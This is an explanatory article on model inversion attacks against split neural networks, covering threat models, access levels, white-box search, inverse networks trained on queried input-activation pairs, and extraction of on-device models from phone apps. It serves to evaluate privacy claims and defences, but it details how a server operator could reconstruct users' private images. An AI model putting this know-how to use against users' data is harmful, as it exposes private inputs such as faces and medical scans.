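# Attacks on split neural networks with and without query access to the client

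## Split models and what a server needs in order to invert them

A split neural network, or split model, is a neural network whose layers are divided between two machines. The client, which might be a phone, a camera or a hospital's computer, holds the private input x and the first layers, f1. The server holds the remaining layers, f2. The client computes the activations z = f1(x) and sends them to the server, which computes f2(z). The result is the same as running the whole model, f2(f1(x)), on a single machine.

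People often describe split models as privacy-preserving because the raw input x never leaves the client, as Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) point out in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*. But z is a function of x, so the server may be able to recover x from z, which is called inversion. How well inversion works depends on how many layers the client runs and what the server knows about those layers.

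### Why models are split

The original reasons for splitting models were speed and battery life. *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) timed the image classifier AlexNet on a mobile development board and on a server. Classifying a 152-kilobyte image took 6 milliseconds on the server's graphics processor and 81 on the board's. But uploading the image to the server took longer than classifying it on the board, at 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi, 180 over LTE and more than 870 over 3G.

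Splitting a network between client and server can work better than running it all on either one, because layers differ in how much data they output and how long they take to run. AlexNet's first convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, produce a lot of data. Its pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, then shrink that data by up to 4.7 times. The fully connected layers, which are the slowest, come near the end. If the client stops after a pooling layer, it has little to send and leaves much of the slow computation to the server. Kang and colleagues built a scheduler that chooses where to split the network based on the network connection and the server's load. Across eight applications, answers arrived 3.1 times faster on average than when everything was sent to the cloud, and the mobile device used 59.5% less energy.

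He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, observed that designers usually didn't consider privacy when they chose where to split a model. They also observed that limits on power and computing pushed designers towards running only a few convolutional layers on the device, which are the easiest layers to invert.

Splitting has since spread well beyond phones and image classifiers. *AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, a clause of the service requirements for 5G networks, describes a device that runs a model up to some layer and sends the intermediate data to the network. The stated aim is to offload the heavy computation and keep the "privacy-sensitive and delay-sensitive parts" on the device. For large language models, the survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the device runs the first and last layers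 and the cloud runs the middle, which contains most of the model. The survey lists stronger privacy as a benefit. In both designs, the device still sends activations to a machine that the user does not control.

### What crosses the cut

In split inference, the model is already trained. The client sends activations to the server, which returns an answer, and the client's half of the model does not change.

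Split learning trains a model that is split in the same way, so the client and server must exchange more data. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for hospitals that want a joint model but cannot pool their patients' records. For each batch, the client computes activations up to the cut and sends them to the server. The server finishes the forward pass, compares the output with the correct labels, and works backwards through its own layers to compute the gradient at the cut, which measures how the error would change if the activations changed. The server returns this gradient, and the client uses it to update its own layers.

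In the simplest version, the server also needs the labels, which may be sensitive information such as a diagnosis. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore also describe a U-shaped version in which the client keeps the final layers and the labels. This hides only the labels, since the client still sends its activations to the server.

Training gives a curious server more information. *LightSplit* (2026), which proposes a defence for split learning, notes that the server sees activations for each individual sample, whereas other forms of distributed training may show it only an aggregate. The server half is also trained alongside the client half, and its successive versions carry information about the client half. Gradients can help too. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on text that uses the gradient to find candidate tokens (words or pieces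 of words) and the activations to choose among them.

Gradients also give the server a way to act on the client. A passive, or honest-but-curious, server follows the protocol and analyses what it receives, while an active server departs from the protocol. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known active attack, feature-space hijacking. The server returns forged gradients that gradually retrain the client half until it produces activations the server already knows how to decode. The attack is powerful, but forged gradients leave traces. *LightSplit* treats passive reconstruction as the main practical threat because clients can detect active attacks, though this is true only of clients that run a detector.

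Split inference involves no gradients, so the server cannot forge them, but it could still tamper with its answers. *What Does the Server See?* (2026), which studies split language models, explicitly assumes that the server does not alter the text it generates to help its attack. Most work on split inference also assumes a well-behaved server that has the activations, which leaves the question of what else the server has.

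### Three kinds of access

He et al. set out the assumptions that most later papers use. They assume a trustworthy client, which computes f1(x) correctly and leaks nothing except the activations, and a server that follows the protocol. They then vary what the server knows and can do.

| Setting | Weights of the client half | Queries to the client half | Data resembling the client's | Attack in the 2019 paper |
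|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Not needed | Not needed | Search for an input that yields the observed activations |
| Black-box | Unknown | Allowed | Helpful | Train an inverse network on input-activation pairs |
| Query-free | Unknown | None | Needed | Build a shadow model of the client half, then search as in the white-box case |

A query here means that the attacker chooses an input, has the client half process it, and sees the resulting activations. Observing any number of activations from other people's inputs does not count as a query, because the attacker never learns which input produced which activations. The last row combines query-free attackers with different knowledge of the client half. Those that know its architecture do better, even without the weights.

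Papers differ on whether a "black-box" attacker can query the client. He et al. call the query-free setting "a special case of the black-box scenario", since in both cases the attacker lacks the weights. A claim that a system "resists black-box inversion" could then mean that it withstood an attacker who sent it thousands of chosen images, or one who could send none. In their later journal version, *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*, He, Zhang and Lee list the three settings side by side. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, likewise keep "black-box" for attackers who can query and put query-free attacks in a separate category. Zhou et al. define black-box access by what the attacker lacks (architecture, weights and gradients), which leaves open whether the attacker can query. Readers therefore have to check whether the attacker in each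 paper could choose inputs.

The term "white-box" can also mislead, though less seriously. Anyone who has the weights can run the client half locally on any input, so white-box access includes unlimited queries to a private copy. Hoefler and colleagues test two attackers and class both as white-box with respect to the client, though one uses the client half only to generate input-activation pairs.

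Some attacks assume that the server has the client's weights. In 2019 He and colleagues argued for this assumption on the grounds that owners commonly download a published model and deploy it unchanged. Lei and colleagues consider it more reasonable now, because many large systems start with a frozen, publicly available image encoder. If the client half is a public encoder, the server's operator can download it too.

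### Scoring a reconstruction

Papers on image inversion mostly report three numbers. The simplest is the mean squared error. For an original image with n pixel values xᵢ and a reconstruction with values x̂ᵢ,

MSE = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

and lower means closer. The peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where 255 is the largest value a pixel can take. Higher is closer. At 40 dB the typical pixel is off by about 2.5 levels out of 255, and at 20 dB by about 25.

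Both measures go pixel by pixel, and people do not. A picture that is slightly too bright all over scores badly and looks fine. The structural similarity index, which Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced in 2004, tries to come closer to human judgement by comparing small windows of the two images:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the window in each image, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ is the covariance, and c and d are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and the placement of light and dark. The score for the image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0.

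He and colleagues treat a reconstruction with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable. This threshold is a convention based on looking at handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and it does not carry over well to other material. In the journal version, they loosen the criterion and count an image as recognisable if its SSIM exceeds 0.3 or its PSNR exceeds 10 dB. The PSNR condition is very weak. Pixel values in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, vary by roughly a quarter of the full range, so a blank grey rectangle scores about 12 dB.

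When the harm at issue is identification, a test has to measure identification directly, because the SSIM threshold can mislead. Hoefler and colleagues reconstructed face photographs from heavily reduced activations, then used a face-recognition network to pick out each person from a gallery of 211. When the client sent only the positions of its largest activations, the reconstructions averaged an SSIM of 0.751, and the network ranked the right person first 24.5% of the time, against 0.47% by chance. When the researchers shuffled those positions in blocks, the reconstructions showed only a generic face, and the network ranked the right person first just 1.1% of the time. Yet SSIM fell only to 0.501, still well above the 2019 threshold. The researchers also warn that a reconstruction that has lost its fine detail can score poorly but still identify someone.

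### Inversion with the client half known

White-box inversion is the easiest case to understand, and the query-free attack of 2019 reuses it as its last step. The attacker has the observed activations z and a working copy of f1. It looks for an input that would have produced z:

x* = argminₓ ‖f1(x) − z‖² + λ TV(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations of a candidate image and the ones the server received. It is zero when the two match. This term would be enough if every input had distinct activations and the search always found the best candidate.

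Neither condition holds in general. A common operation in these networks, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, and pooling throws away all but the largest value in a neighbourhood. Many different images can then lead to nearly the same z, and most of them look like static. The second term steers the search towards images that look natural. TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

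TV(x) = Σ ((x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² + (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))²)^(β/2)

where x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j, and the sum runs over the whole image. With β = 1, the value the paper uses, the penalty discourages speckle but tolerates a sharp edge between two smooth regions, which is how most photographs look. The number λ sets how much smoothness counts against matching. The deeper the cut, the less z pins down the image and the larger λ should be. He and colleagues call the method regularized maximum likelihood estimation, and later papers shorten this to rMLE.

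The search is ordinary gradient descent. It starts from a uniform grey image, runs it through f1, and computes how the objective would change with each pixel. Then it adjusts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the objective and repeats. The 2019 experiments used 500 fairly large steps for shallow cuts and 5,000 smaller ones for deep cuts. The attacker doesn't need to train a model or have example data, but must repeat the search for every image it wants to recover.

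He and colleagues tried this on two networks. The first, LeNet-5, had two convolutional and three fully connected layers and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The second had six convolutional and two fully connected layers and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column of the table gives their PSNR figures as a typical error per pixel.

| Dataset | Client runs up to | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | Typical pixel error, out of 255 |
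|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1st convolutional layer | 39.69 | 0.997 | 3 |
| MNIST | 2nd convolutional layer and ReLU | 15.10 | 0.600 | 45 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1st convolutional layer | 37.59 | 0.996 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4th convolutional layer and ReLU | 19.47 | 0.694 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6th convolutional layer and ReLU | 13.38 | 0.163 | 55 |

When the model is split after one layer, the server can recover the picture almost exactly. After four layers, the recovered picture is degraded but still easily recognisable. After six, the paper describes the results as hardly recognisable, and their PSNR of 13.38 dB is barely better than that of the grey rectangle the search started from.

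The smoothness penalty seems to have mattered less than the formula suggests. He et al. report the same MNIST scores in the journal version, where they state that they set λ to zero for every cut before the first fully connected layer. At those cuts, the attack therefore reconstructed the digits by matching activations alone.

These are small models from 2019, and the images measure 28 or 32 pixels on a side, so the "six layers" in the table is not a safe depth for every network. Lei and colleagues reran the same attack on much larger public image encoders, using photographs 224 pixels on a side. They scored the results with MS-SSIM, a variant of SSIM that compares images at several resolutions, so the 0.3 threshold does not apply. On a version of CLIP with twelve main layers, the 2019 attack reached 0.861 after three layers, 0.689 after six and 0.388 after all twelve. The reconstructions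 still got worse with depth, but six layers of CLIP hid far less of the image than six layers of the small CIFAR-10 classifier.

Their next attack, DRAG, replaces the smoothness penalty with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that turns random noise into a picture through many small denoising steps. At each step, the attack pushes the picture towards one whose activations match z. After all twelve layers of CLIP, DRAG scored 0.674, compared with 0.388 for the 2019 method. Although the server receives only the encoder's final output in this case, the pictures it recovers still closely resemble the originals.

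The gain depends heavily on the generator's training data. When Lei and colleagues used a generator trained only on photographs of bedrooms, the score after twelve layers dropped to 0.396, barely above that of the old attack, although DRAG still did better on two other measures of similarity. The test used only thirty images, ten from each of three datasets, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But the drop is large, which suggests that at deep cuts much of the picture comes from the attacker's general knowledge of what photographs look like. Some of the convincing detail in such a reconstruction may therefore come from the generator rather than the original image.

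Even when the server has the weights, searching is not always its best option. Hoefler and colleagues compared a search of this kind, including the smoothness penalty, with a network trained on input-activation pairs to map activations directly back to images. Both attacked a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, cut after its second group of layers. The trained network scored a higher SSIM than the search on both small natural images (0.559 versus 0.436) and faces (0.840 versus 0.516). A developer who tests a split model only with the white-box search and gets poor images therefore can't conclude that other attacks would also do poorly.

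## Establishing whether the server can query the client

An inverse network learns from input-activation pairs. The protocol of a split model gives the server no way to request these pairs, because no message makes the client process an input the server chooses. But the server's operator, which may be a company, a cloud provider or a university laboratory, can install apps, open customer accounts and download published models like anyone else. Whether it can query the client therefore depends mostly on how the model's owner distributes the client half and who may use it.

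The client half itself is the most useful thing the operator can get. Without it, the operator needs to know some of the inputs that pass through a client and which of the activations the server receives came from them. That client must run the same client half as the people whose data is at risk.

### Obtaining the client half

A company that trains a whole model, cuts it in two and ships the first part in its own app already has the client half. Only the depth of the cut and any defence the app adds then protect users from the company. He and colleagues exclude this case from their threat model, in which the model's owner runs the client device and an outside cloud provider runs the server. To tell the two arrangements apart, a reader has to find out who trained the model, who issues updates to the client half, and whether that organisation also runs the server or can read what it receives.

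In split learning, nobody has the final client half of the model in advance, because training changes it. The server usually knows the architecture. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* that the two sides have to agree on it beforehand so that they can exchange data and the model can converge. The server may also have issued the starting weights. But the client changes its weights after every batch, and the server can't work out those changes from the gradient at the cut, because they also depend on the private input.

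The current weights can still reach the server when several clients train one model. Often the clients take turns, and each starts from the weights of the client that trained before it. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) describes handing the weights over either directly between clients or through a central server. If the central server also runs f2, and the clients don't encrypt the weights, its operator gets a full copy of the client half at each handover. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes hybrid designs in which clients train separately and then combine their client halves. Something similar can happen there, because whoever combines the halves sees the result.

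Zhu and colleagues call it an "extremely strong" assumption that the server knows the client's weights. That is fair when clients pass their weights directly to one another, but a server that relays the weights in readable form does know them.

If the client half is a published image encoder or language model, downloading it gives the operator the exact weights only when the developer has not trained it further. Otherwise, the published version is an approximation, though it may still be useful. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on models stored on phones, describes an attack on Android apps whose developers had adapted a public model to their own task. The attackers identified the public model, built a similar one, and used it to craft inputs that the app would misclassify. They succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. This figure doesn't measure how often inversion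 would succeed, because reconstructing a photograph is a different task from fooling a classifier, but it does show that outsiders can often identify the public model from which an app's model was built.

### Recovering a private model from a device

If the weights are private, the operator can install the app on its own phone and try to recover the model from it. Several groups have measured how often this works. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, analysed 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning on the device. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all. The researchers recovered models from 66% of the rest, so models could be obtained from about four in five of the apps overall.

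The earlier *SoK*, a survey of model extraction (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), reports that the proportion of unprotected models ranged from 34% to 76% across the three app stores in that study. One model appeared in more than 80 apps, so anyone who recovered it from one app had it for all of them.

Newer tools have produced similar totals. *DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,511 top apps from Google Play and extracted and reused models from 1,250 of them (82.73%). *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) was designed to let app stores add ownership marks to models in apps that developers had already published, which required recovering each model, altering it and rebuilding the app. The whole process worked for 327 of 403 apps (81.14%), so recovery alone must have worked at least that often.

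There is less evidence on Apple's devices. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (November 2026) covers 1,137 model artefacts from Apple's ecosystem and reports that 368 of them exposed learned parameters in plaintext. Models in a phone's system software are not necessarily safer than those in ordinary apps. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers recovered the model inside an Android system service.

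Other findings suggest that recovery is harder. In a pilot test for *THEMIS*, the method that Sun and colleagues had developed failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a systematic review, gives success rates for model theft from 33.83% to 99%. When Nayan and colleagues tried published tools on real models, some tools did worse than their papers had reported, and others could not be reproduced. The 2026 survey by Huang and colleagues calls model theft "far from trivial" where developers use their own encryption and software frameworks. It also distinguishes reaching a model from recovering it in a complete, usable form.

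The rates in these studies are for on-device models in general, not specifically for the client halves of split models. But the phone still has to load and run the client half, so there is no obvious reason why it should be harder to recover. A developer who relies on the client half staying secret therefore needs evidence about that particular app, such as a competent outside tester's failed attempt to recover it. Encryption of the file is only weak evidence that the client half will stay secret.

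### Obtaining pairs without the weights

A server's operator often doesn't need to recover the model. It can install the app, supply its own photographs and read the activations when they reach its server, without taking the app apart or defeating any encryption. Secure hardware can hide a model's weights even from the phone's owner, but it doesn't prevent this, because the phone still sends out the activations.

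The 2026 survey describes an attack in which Cao and colleagues used apps in much this way. They ran Android apps on many inputs and trained imitations of the apps' models on the responses. These responses were the models' final answers, since an outsider, unlike the operator of a split model's server, does not normally receive activations.

The method works only if the operator's phone runs the same client half as everyone else's, so it fails if each phone trains or personalises its own. A developer can check this by giving the same input to two installations and comparing the activations. If they match, a pair from one phone is valid for the other. If they differ, the client halves may be different, or each phone may be adding random noise to the output of the same client half, so the developer has to repeat the comparison with the noise switched off. After an update to the client half,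 old pairs are less useful against new activations, but they still fit any activations that the server stored before the update.

An open prediction service gives the operator the same opportunity without a phone. He and colleagues justify their query setting with this case, in which the model's owner lets end users submit inputs. An ordinary customer gets back only an answer, such as a label, but a cloud provider that runs the later layers can sign up as a customer, submit an image, and find the corresponding activations in its own incoming traffic. Matching the image to its activations is easy if requests arrive one at a time or carry an account number, and harder if the owner mixes many customers' requests together first.

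The public service also has to use the same client half as the private one. If a hospital publicly demonstrates one model but processes its patients' scans with another, the cloud provider gets no pairs for the second model. He et al. advise owners to keep untrusted participants away from the query interface. This is practical for a service with a short list of approved customers, but a service that accepts anyone with an email address can't easily tell whether a customer works for the cloud provider.

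Even if split learning involves no public app or service, the server's operator could have an accomplice among the clients. When clients train in turn and pass on their weights, the accomplice has the full client half of the network during its own turn. If the victim trains next, it starts from the same weights, and the accomplice's copy gradually becomes outdated as the victim trains. Shabbir and colleagues warn that colluding parties can exploit training in turns, but they are discussing poisoned data and hidden backdoors, not inversion.

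Colluding with a client helps the server's operator only if the clients share a client half. Hospitals that hold the same kind of record for different patients can share one. Shabbir and colleagues also describe a bank and an online shop that hold different facts about the same customers. The bank's and shop's client halves take different inputs, so knowing the shop's weights helps little in inverting the bank's activations. If only one client trains with the server, the operator has nobody to collude with.

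Finally, the operator may learn some inputs after the client has processed them. A user might publish a photograph that the app processed months ago, or a medical scan might become evidence in a court case. If the server has kept the activations and the operator can tell which ones belong to that image, the operator can use the image and its activations to help train an inverse network without querying the client. The risk depends heavily on how long the server keeps activations and whether it stores them with a time or a user's name.

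No study here measures how often inputs leak in this way. The closest case in research is PCAT, an attack on split learning that Gao and Zhang published in 2023. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) gives PCAT 5% of the private images from one dataset and 10% from another in its comparisons. It criticises PCAT for relying on part of the client's private data, arguing that a server with such data contradicts the purpose of split learning. That is a good reason not to treat such access as normal, but it doesn't rule out a leak. Even after a leak, the operator has only private samples until it matches them to their activations.

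### Why researchers disagree about queries

Erdoğan and colleagues hold that a split-learning server cannot query the client half of the network because the clients control its inputs. A server that sent queries would go beyond what the protocol allows. In their example, a researcher runs the server and designs the model, and health-care providers are the clients. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the server can't feed an input to the client half and observe the result, and they call this the main challenge for an attacker. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* calls building an inverse network from queried pairs "impractical for SL". The three papers' attacks, UnSplit, SDAR and FORA, all work without queries.

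He and colleagues studied split inference, where the model is finished and its owner may offer it to the public. The other three papers study training, where a limited group of partners feed in their own records and the client half keeps changing. Queries are harder to arrange in that setting, and the pairs go out of date as the client half changes. Zhu and colleagues themselves consider split inference more vulnerable because its client half stays fixed. It is therefore consistent to say that a photo app's server can query its clients and a hospital consortium's server can't.

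The disagreement is also partly about what following the protocol means. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, point out that a "passive" attacker in machine learning only observes, whereas a "passive" party in cryptography follows the protocol but may be free to choose its own inputs. If a server's operator enrols its own client and feeds it selected images, every message is legitimate and the operator still gets its pairs. Erdoğan and colleagues' argument applies only to a server that acts alone, not to an operator that can also join as a client or recruit one.

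Assuming that the server cannot query the client is cautious for a researcher demonstrating an attack, because an attack that succeeds without queries would also be available to a server that can make them, but it is generous for a developer trying to show that a system is safe, because it leaves attacks that need queries out of the test. A developer who cites these papers as a reason to skip a query test should first show that the system resembles the case of the researcher and the health-care providers, with no public app, no open enrolment and no weights passing through the server.

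### A ladder of access

The possible answers form a ladder, from least access to most.

| Access | What the attacker has | How an attacker comes to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only | The activations z | Intercepts or stores the traffic without running the model |
| Activations plus the server half | z and f2 | Runs the server, with no other source of information |
| A few pairs | The above, and some inputs matched to their activations | Keeps old activations and later learns some of the inputs |
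| Unlimited queries | The above, and activations for any input it chooses | Installs the app, signs up for the service or enrols a client |
| Full weights | f1 and f2 | Built, downloaded, relayed or recovered the client half |

A server normally has at least the second level of access, because it needs f2 to do its job. Mazzone and colleagues call this partial access "gray-box". They found that attacks that reconstruct training data from a model depend heavily on having its first layers, which a split-learning server lacks. Attacks that only test whether a particular record was in the training data depend more on the last layers. Both kinds of attack work from the model and do not invert activations, so the result is only indirect evidence that a higher level of access makes inversion easier.

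Whatever its level of access, the attacker may or may not know the architecture of the client half, and may or may not have auxiliary data. Zhu and colleagues, for example, first assume that the server knows the architecture, and later that it knows only the sizes of the client half's input and output. A careful privacy claim includes the assumptions about architecture and auxiliary data, along with the level of access.

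Unlimited query access is also an idealisation. An owner can charge for requests, cap them or look for suspicious accounts. These measures slow down an attacker who has to query a live client, but not one who has the full weights.

If an app runs an unmodified public image encoder on the phone, the server's operator has access to the full weights, no matter who wrote the app. Encrypting the copy on the phone doesn't prevent this.

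If a phone app contains a private client half that is the same for every user, a server operator that can install the app can at least query that half without limit. If the operator also wrote the app, it has the client half's full weights. If another company wrote it, the operator may be able to recover the weights, and the studies of Android apps suggest that its chances are good. A developer who tests such an app only against an attacker without query access is therefore testing against a weaker attacker than the operator.

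A chain of shops has a stronger case for assuming the server can't query the client if it runs its own model on its own security cameras and rents a cloud server for the later layers. The cloud provider can't install the client half or sign up for the service, so it has only the activations and the server half. If it kept the activations and some of the footage later became public, it would gain a few pairs of images and activations. One of its employees could also make a crude query by walking into a shop and holding a picture up to a camera, though the employee would know only roughly what the camera saw, not the exact pixels it recorded.

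When hospitals train a model together and pass one set of client weights along, the server can have the least access or the most, depending on how they send the weights. If they send them directly to one another over connections that the server can't read, the server has only the activations, the server half and probably the architecture. If they send them through the server unencrypted, it also has the client weights. A dishonest hospital could also give the server a full copy of the weights during its turn.

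The server can also gain query access after training. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* describes a server that keeps the activations from the final round of training to invert later. If the hospitals then release the model as a phone app, with the same client half on every phone, the server's operator can install the app and make unlimited queries. The pairs of inputs and activations it collects would come from almost the same client half that produced the stored activations, so they could help it attack the records of patients who never used the app.

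## Testing with queries: learning the inverse from input-activation pairs

The standard way to test how useful input-activation pairs are to an operator is to train a network on them that inverts the client's half of the model, predicting inputs from activations. He et al. (2019) called this the inverse network, and most later attacks that use queries build on it.

### Training the inverse network

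The tester chooses a set of inputs x₁, …, xₘ, has the client half process each one, and records the activations. These pairs are the training data for a new network g, which takes activations and outputs an image. Training looks for the g with the smallest average squared pixel error:

min over g of (1/m) Σᵢ ‖g(f1(xᵢ)) − xᵢ‖²

The tester then runs g on the activations of images that were not among the pairs and compares the outputs with the original images. A real attacker doesn't have the originals and just looks at the outputs.

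Unlike the white-box search, this attack doesn't need the client half's weights. The formula above uses only f1's outputs, which the attacker has already recorded, and the gradient that trains g passes only through g. The architecture of g can be entirely different from that of f1, as it was in He et al. The attacker does need the dimensions of the activations, but it can read these off the data it receives. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which the attacker doesn't even know which layer the activations come from.

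A trained inverse network is also fast. *Ginver* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its inverse network took 0.68 seconds on 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 446 seconds for the 2019 white-box search, when the target network was cut after its sixth convolutional layer.

The squared error has a side effect that matters when reading the results. If several different images produce the same activations, the output with the lowest expected error is their average:

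g*(z) = E[x | f1(x) = z]

Suppose the activations show that a shirt has thin stripes but not where each stripe falls. The best reconstruction under this loss is a plain shirt in the average colour. A perfectly trained inverse network therefore renders sharply only what the activations determine and blurs the rest.

### Which images to query with

He et al. trained inverse networks on three kinds of query data: the images used to train the split model, other images from the same distribution, and random noise. The SSIM scores for each are below.

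| Query images | MNIST, 1st conv. layer | MNIST, 2nd conv. layer and ReLU | CIFAR-10, 1st conv. layer | CIFAR-10, 4th conv. layer and ReLU | CIFAR-10, 6th conv. layer and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training set | 0.989 | 0.733 | 0.999 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Same distribution | 0.995 | 0.805 | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Random noise | 0.719 | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

The attacker gained little from having the model's own training images, except perhaps at the deepest cut, but real images worked much better than noise. At the fourth CIFAR-10 layer, replacing real images from the same distribution with noise lowered the SSIM from 0.68 to 0.29 and the PSNR from 19.4 to 12.8 dB, which is close to what a blank grey rectangle scores.

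Training on noise worked perfectly at the first CIFAR-10 layer, probably because that layer is a plain convolution with no ReLU after it. It turns three colour values per pixel into 64 numbers by a fixed linear rule, and the same inverse rule works for noise and photographs. In deeper layers, ReLUs and pooling discard information, and what they discard depends on the image. The inverse network then has to infer the missing information from patterns in its training data, and noise contains no edges, skies or faces to learn from.

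When trained on real images, the inverse network roughly matched or beat the white-box search at all five cuts, even though the search had the client's weights. After the second MNIST layer, the network scored 0.733 and the search 0.600. The search used at most the assumption that images tend to be smooth, whereas the inverse network had learned what these particular images look like from tens of thousands of examples.

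He and colleagues advise owners to train on data whose distribution the attacker doesn't know. This is hard with ordinary photographs, because an attack can work even when the attacker's data only loosely matches the owner's. Hoefler and colleagues found that their decoder still worked on classes of image missing from its training pairs. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained an attack called FIA-Flow on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied it unchanged to another collection, COCO. It beat rival methods that ran a separate search for every COCO image. An operator attacking a photo app can therefore query with almost any public photographs, but one attacking a hospital's scans would need similar scans.

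### Copying the client half first

The attacker can also use the same pairs less directly, by training a copy of the client half to produce the recorded activations and then running the white-box search on the copy. He and colleagues compared the two approaches and recommend the inverse network, which scored an SSIM of 0.733 against the copy's 0.610 after the second MNIST layer, and 0.312 against 0.115 after the sixth CIFAR-10 layer. The two were level after the fourth CIFAR-10 layer, and the copy was slightly ahead after the first MNIST layer.

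The copies seem to have been good, since searching with them scored within about 0.01 of searching with the real weights after the second MNIST layer and the fourth CIFAR-10 layer. At those cuts, the 2019 search method was mostly what limited this approach. An attacker with a good copy could run a stronger white-box search on it, such as Lei and colleagues' DRAG, which needs gradients through the client half and so can't work from queries alone. The 2019 comparison is therefore weak evidence that copying is the worse option today.

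### How many queries it takes

Erdoğan and colleagues report the smallest query counts. They measured how many queries the inverse network needed to match the PSNR of UnSplit, their own attack, which makes no queries. With the model cut after one layer, the inverse network needed 12 queries on MNIST, 17 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 42 on CIFAR-10. With the cut after four layers, it needed 70, 76 and 71.

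UnSplit sets a low bar, so the figures of 12 to 76 queries measure how quickly an attacker with queries overtakes one without them, not how many queries a good reconstruction needs. On CIFAR-10, UnSplit's mean squared error was 0.051 after one layer and 0.096 after four. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such code, these errors correspond to about 12.9 and 10.2 dB, compared with about 12 for the grey rectangle. The inverse network of He and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, reached 49.9 dB after one layer of a similar classifier and 19.8 dB after four.

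Hoefler and colleagues report that a decoder trained on as few as 100 images beat their white-box search. This is a more demanding comparison, though how demanding depends on what the client sends. In the study's main case, the client sent only the largest 5% of its activations, which cut the search's SSIM on small natural images by about half, to 0.213.

Ren and colleagues systematically varied the number of pairs. They attacked ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, near its output, where little spatial detail survives. The third column gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier labelled correctly. The fourth gives the share in which a vision-language model, comparing descriptions of the original and the reconstruction, found the same main object in both.

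| Pairs | PSNR (dB) | Correct label | Same main object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 20.31 | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| 1,024 | 20.04 | 27.7% | 14.5% |
| 256 | 19.45 | 31.1% | 12.8% |
| 128 | 19.01 | 27.7% | 12.5% |

Using 32 times fewer pairs lowered reconstruction quality by only 1.3 dB. But FIA-Flow starts from Stable Diffusion, so most of its information about photographs comes from that model's enormous training set. The pairs mainly train it to translate activations into a form that Stable Diffusion can use. The results at this depth were also modest regardless of the number of pairs. The small differences in the third column are hard to interpret, since 256 pairs gave better results than 1,024.

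Other attacks have used far more pairs. Ren and colleagues list a diffusion-based attack that used 40,000, and Perera and colleagues used 68,410. The researchers chose these amounts, and nothing suggests that they are minimums.

These numbers suggest that limiting requests is unlikely to stop the attack. The attacker can collect all its pairs before training starts, slowly enough to avoid attention, and reuse them against every user with the same client half. At 100 requests a day, one account collects 4,096 pairs in 41 days, and ten accounts do it in less than a week. A developer should therefore report a curve of the attack's success at, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest number, an attacker who collects more pairs would do better than the test did.

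### Queries without similar images

Yin and colleagues object that an attacker who wants to steal sensitive images may not have similar images to use as auxiliary data. Their attack, Ginver, instead uses the activations of the server's users, which the server has in abundance.

Ginver trains a decoder G on those activations. The attacker doesn't know the original images, so it can't measure pixel error. Instead it puts the decoder's picture through the client half and checks whether the activations match:

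‖f1(G(z)) − z‖² + λ TV(G(z))

The second term is the same kind of smoothness penalty as in the white-box search. To improve G, the attacker has to know how the mismatch D(x) = ‖f1(x) − z‖² changes as the picture x changes. With the weights it can compute this exactly. In the black-box version it estimates the answer by trial and error. It adds faint random noise to the decoder's picture x̂, queries the client half with the result, records the new mismatch, and repeats with different noise:

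∂D/∂x̂ ≈ (1/(nσ)) Σᵢ δᵢ D(x̂ + σδᵢ)

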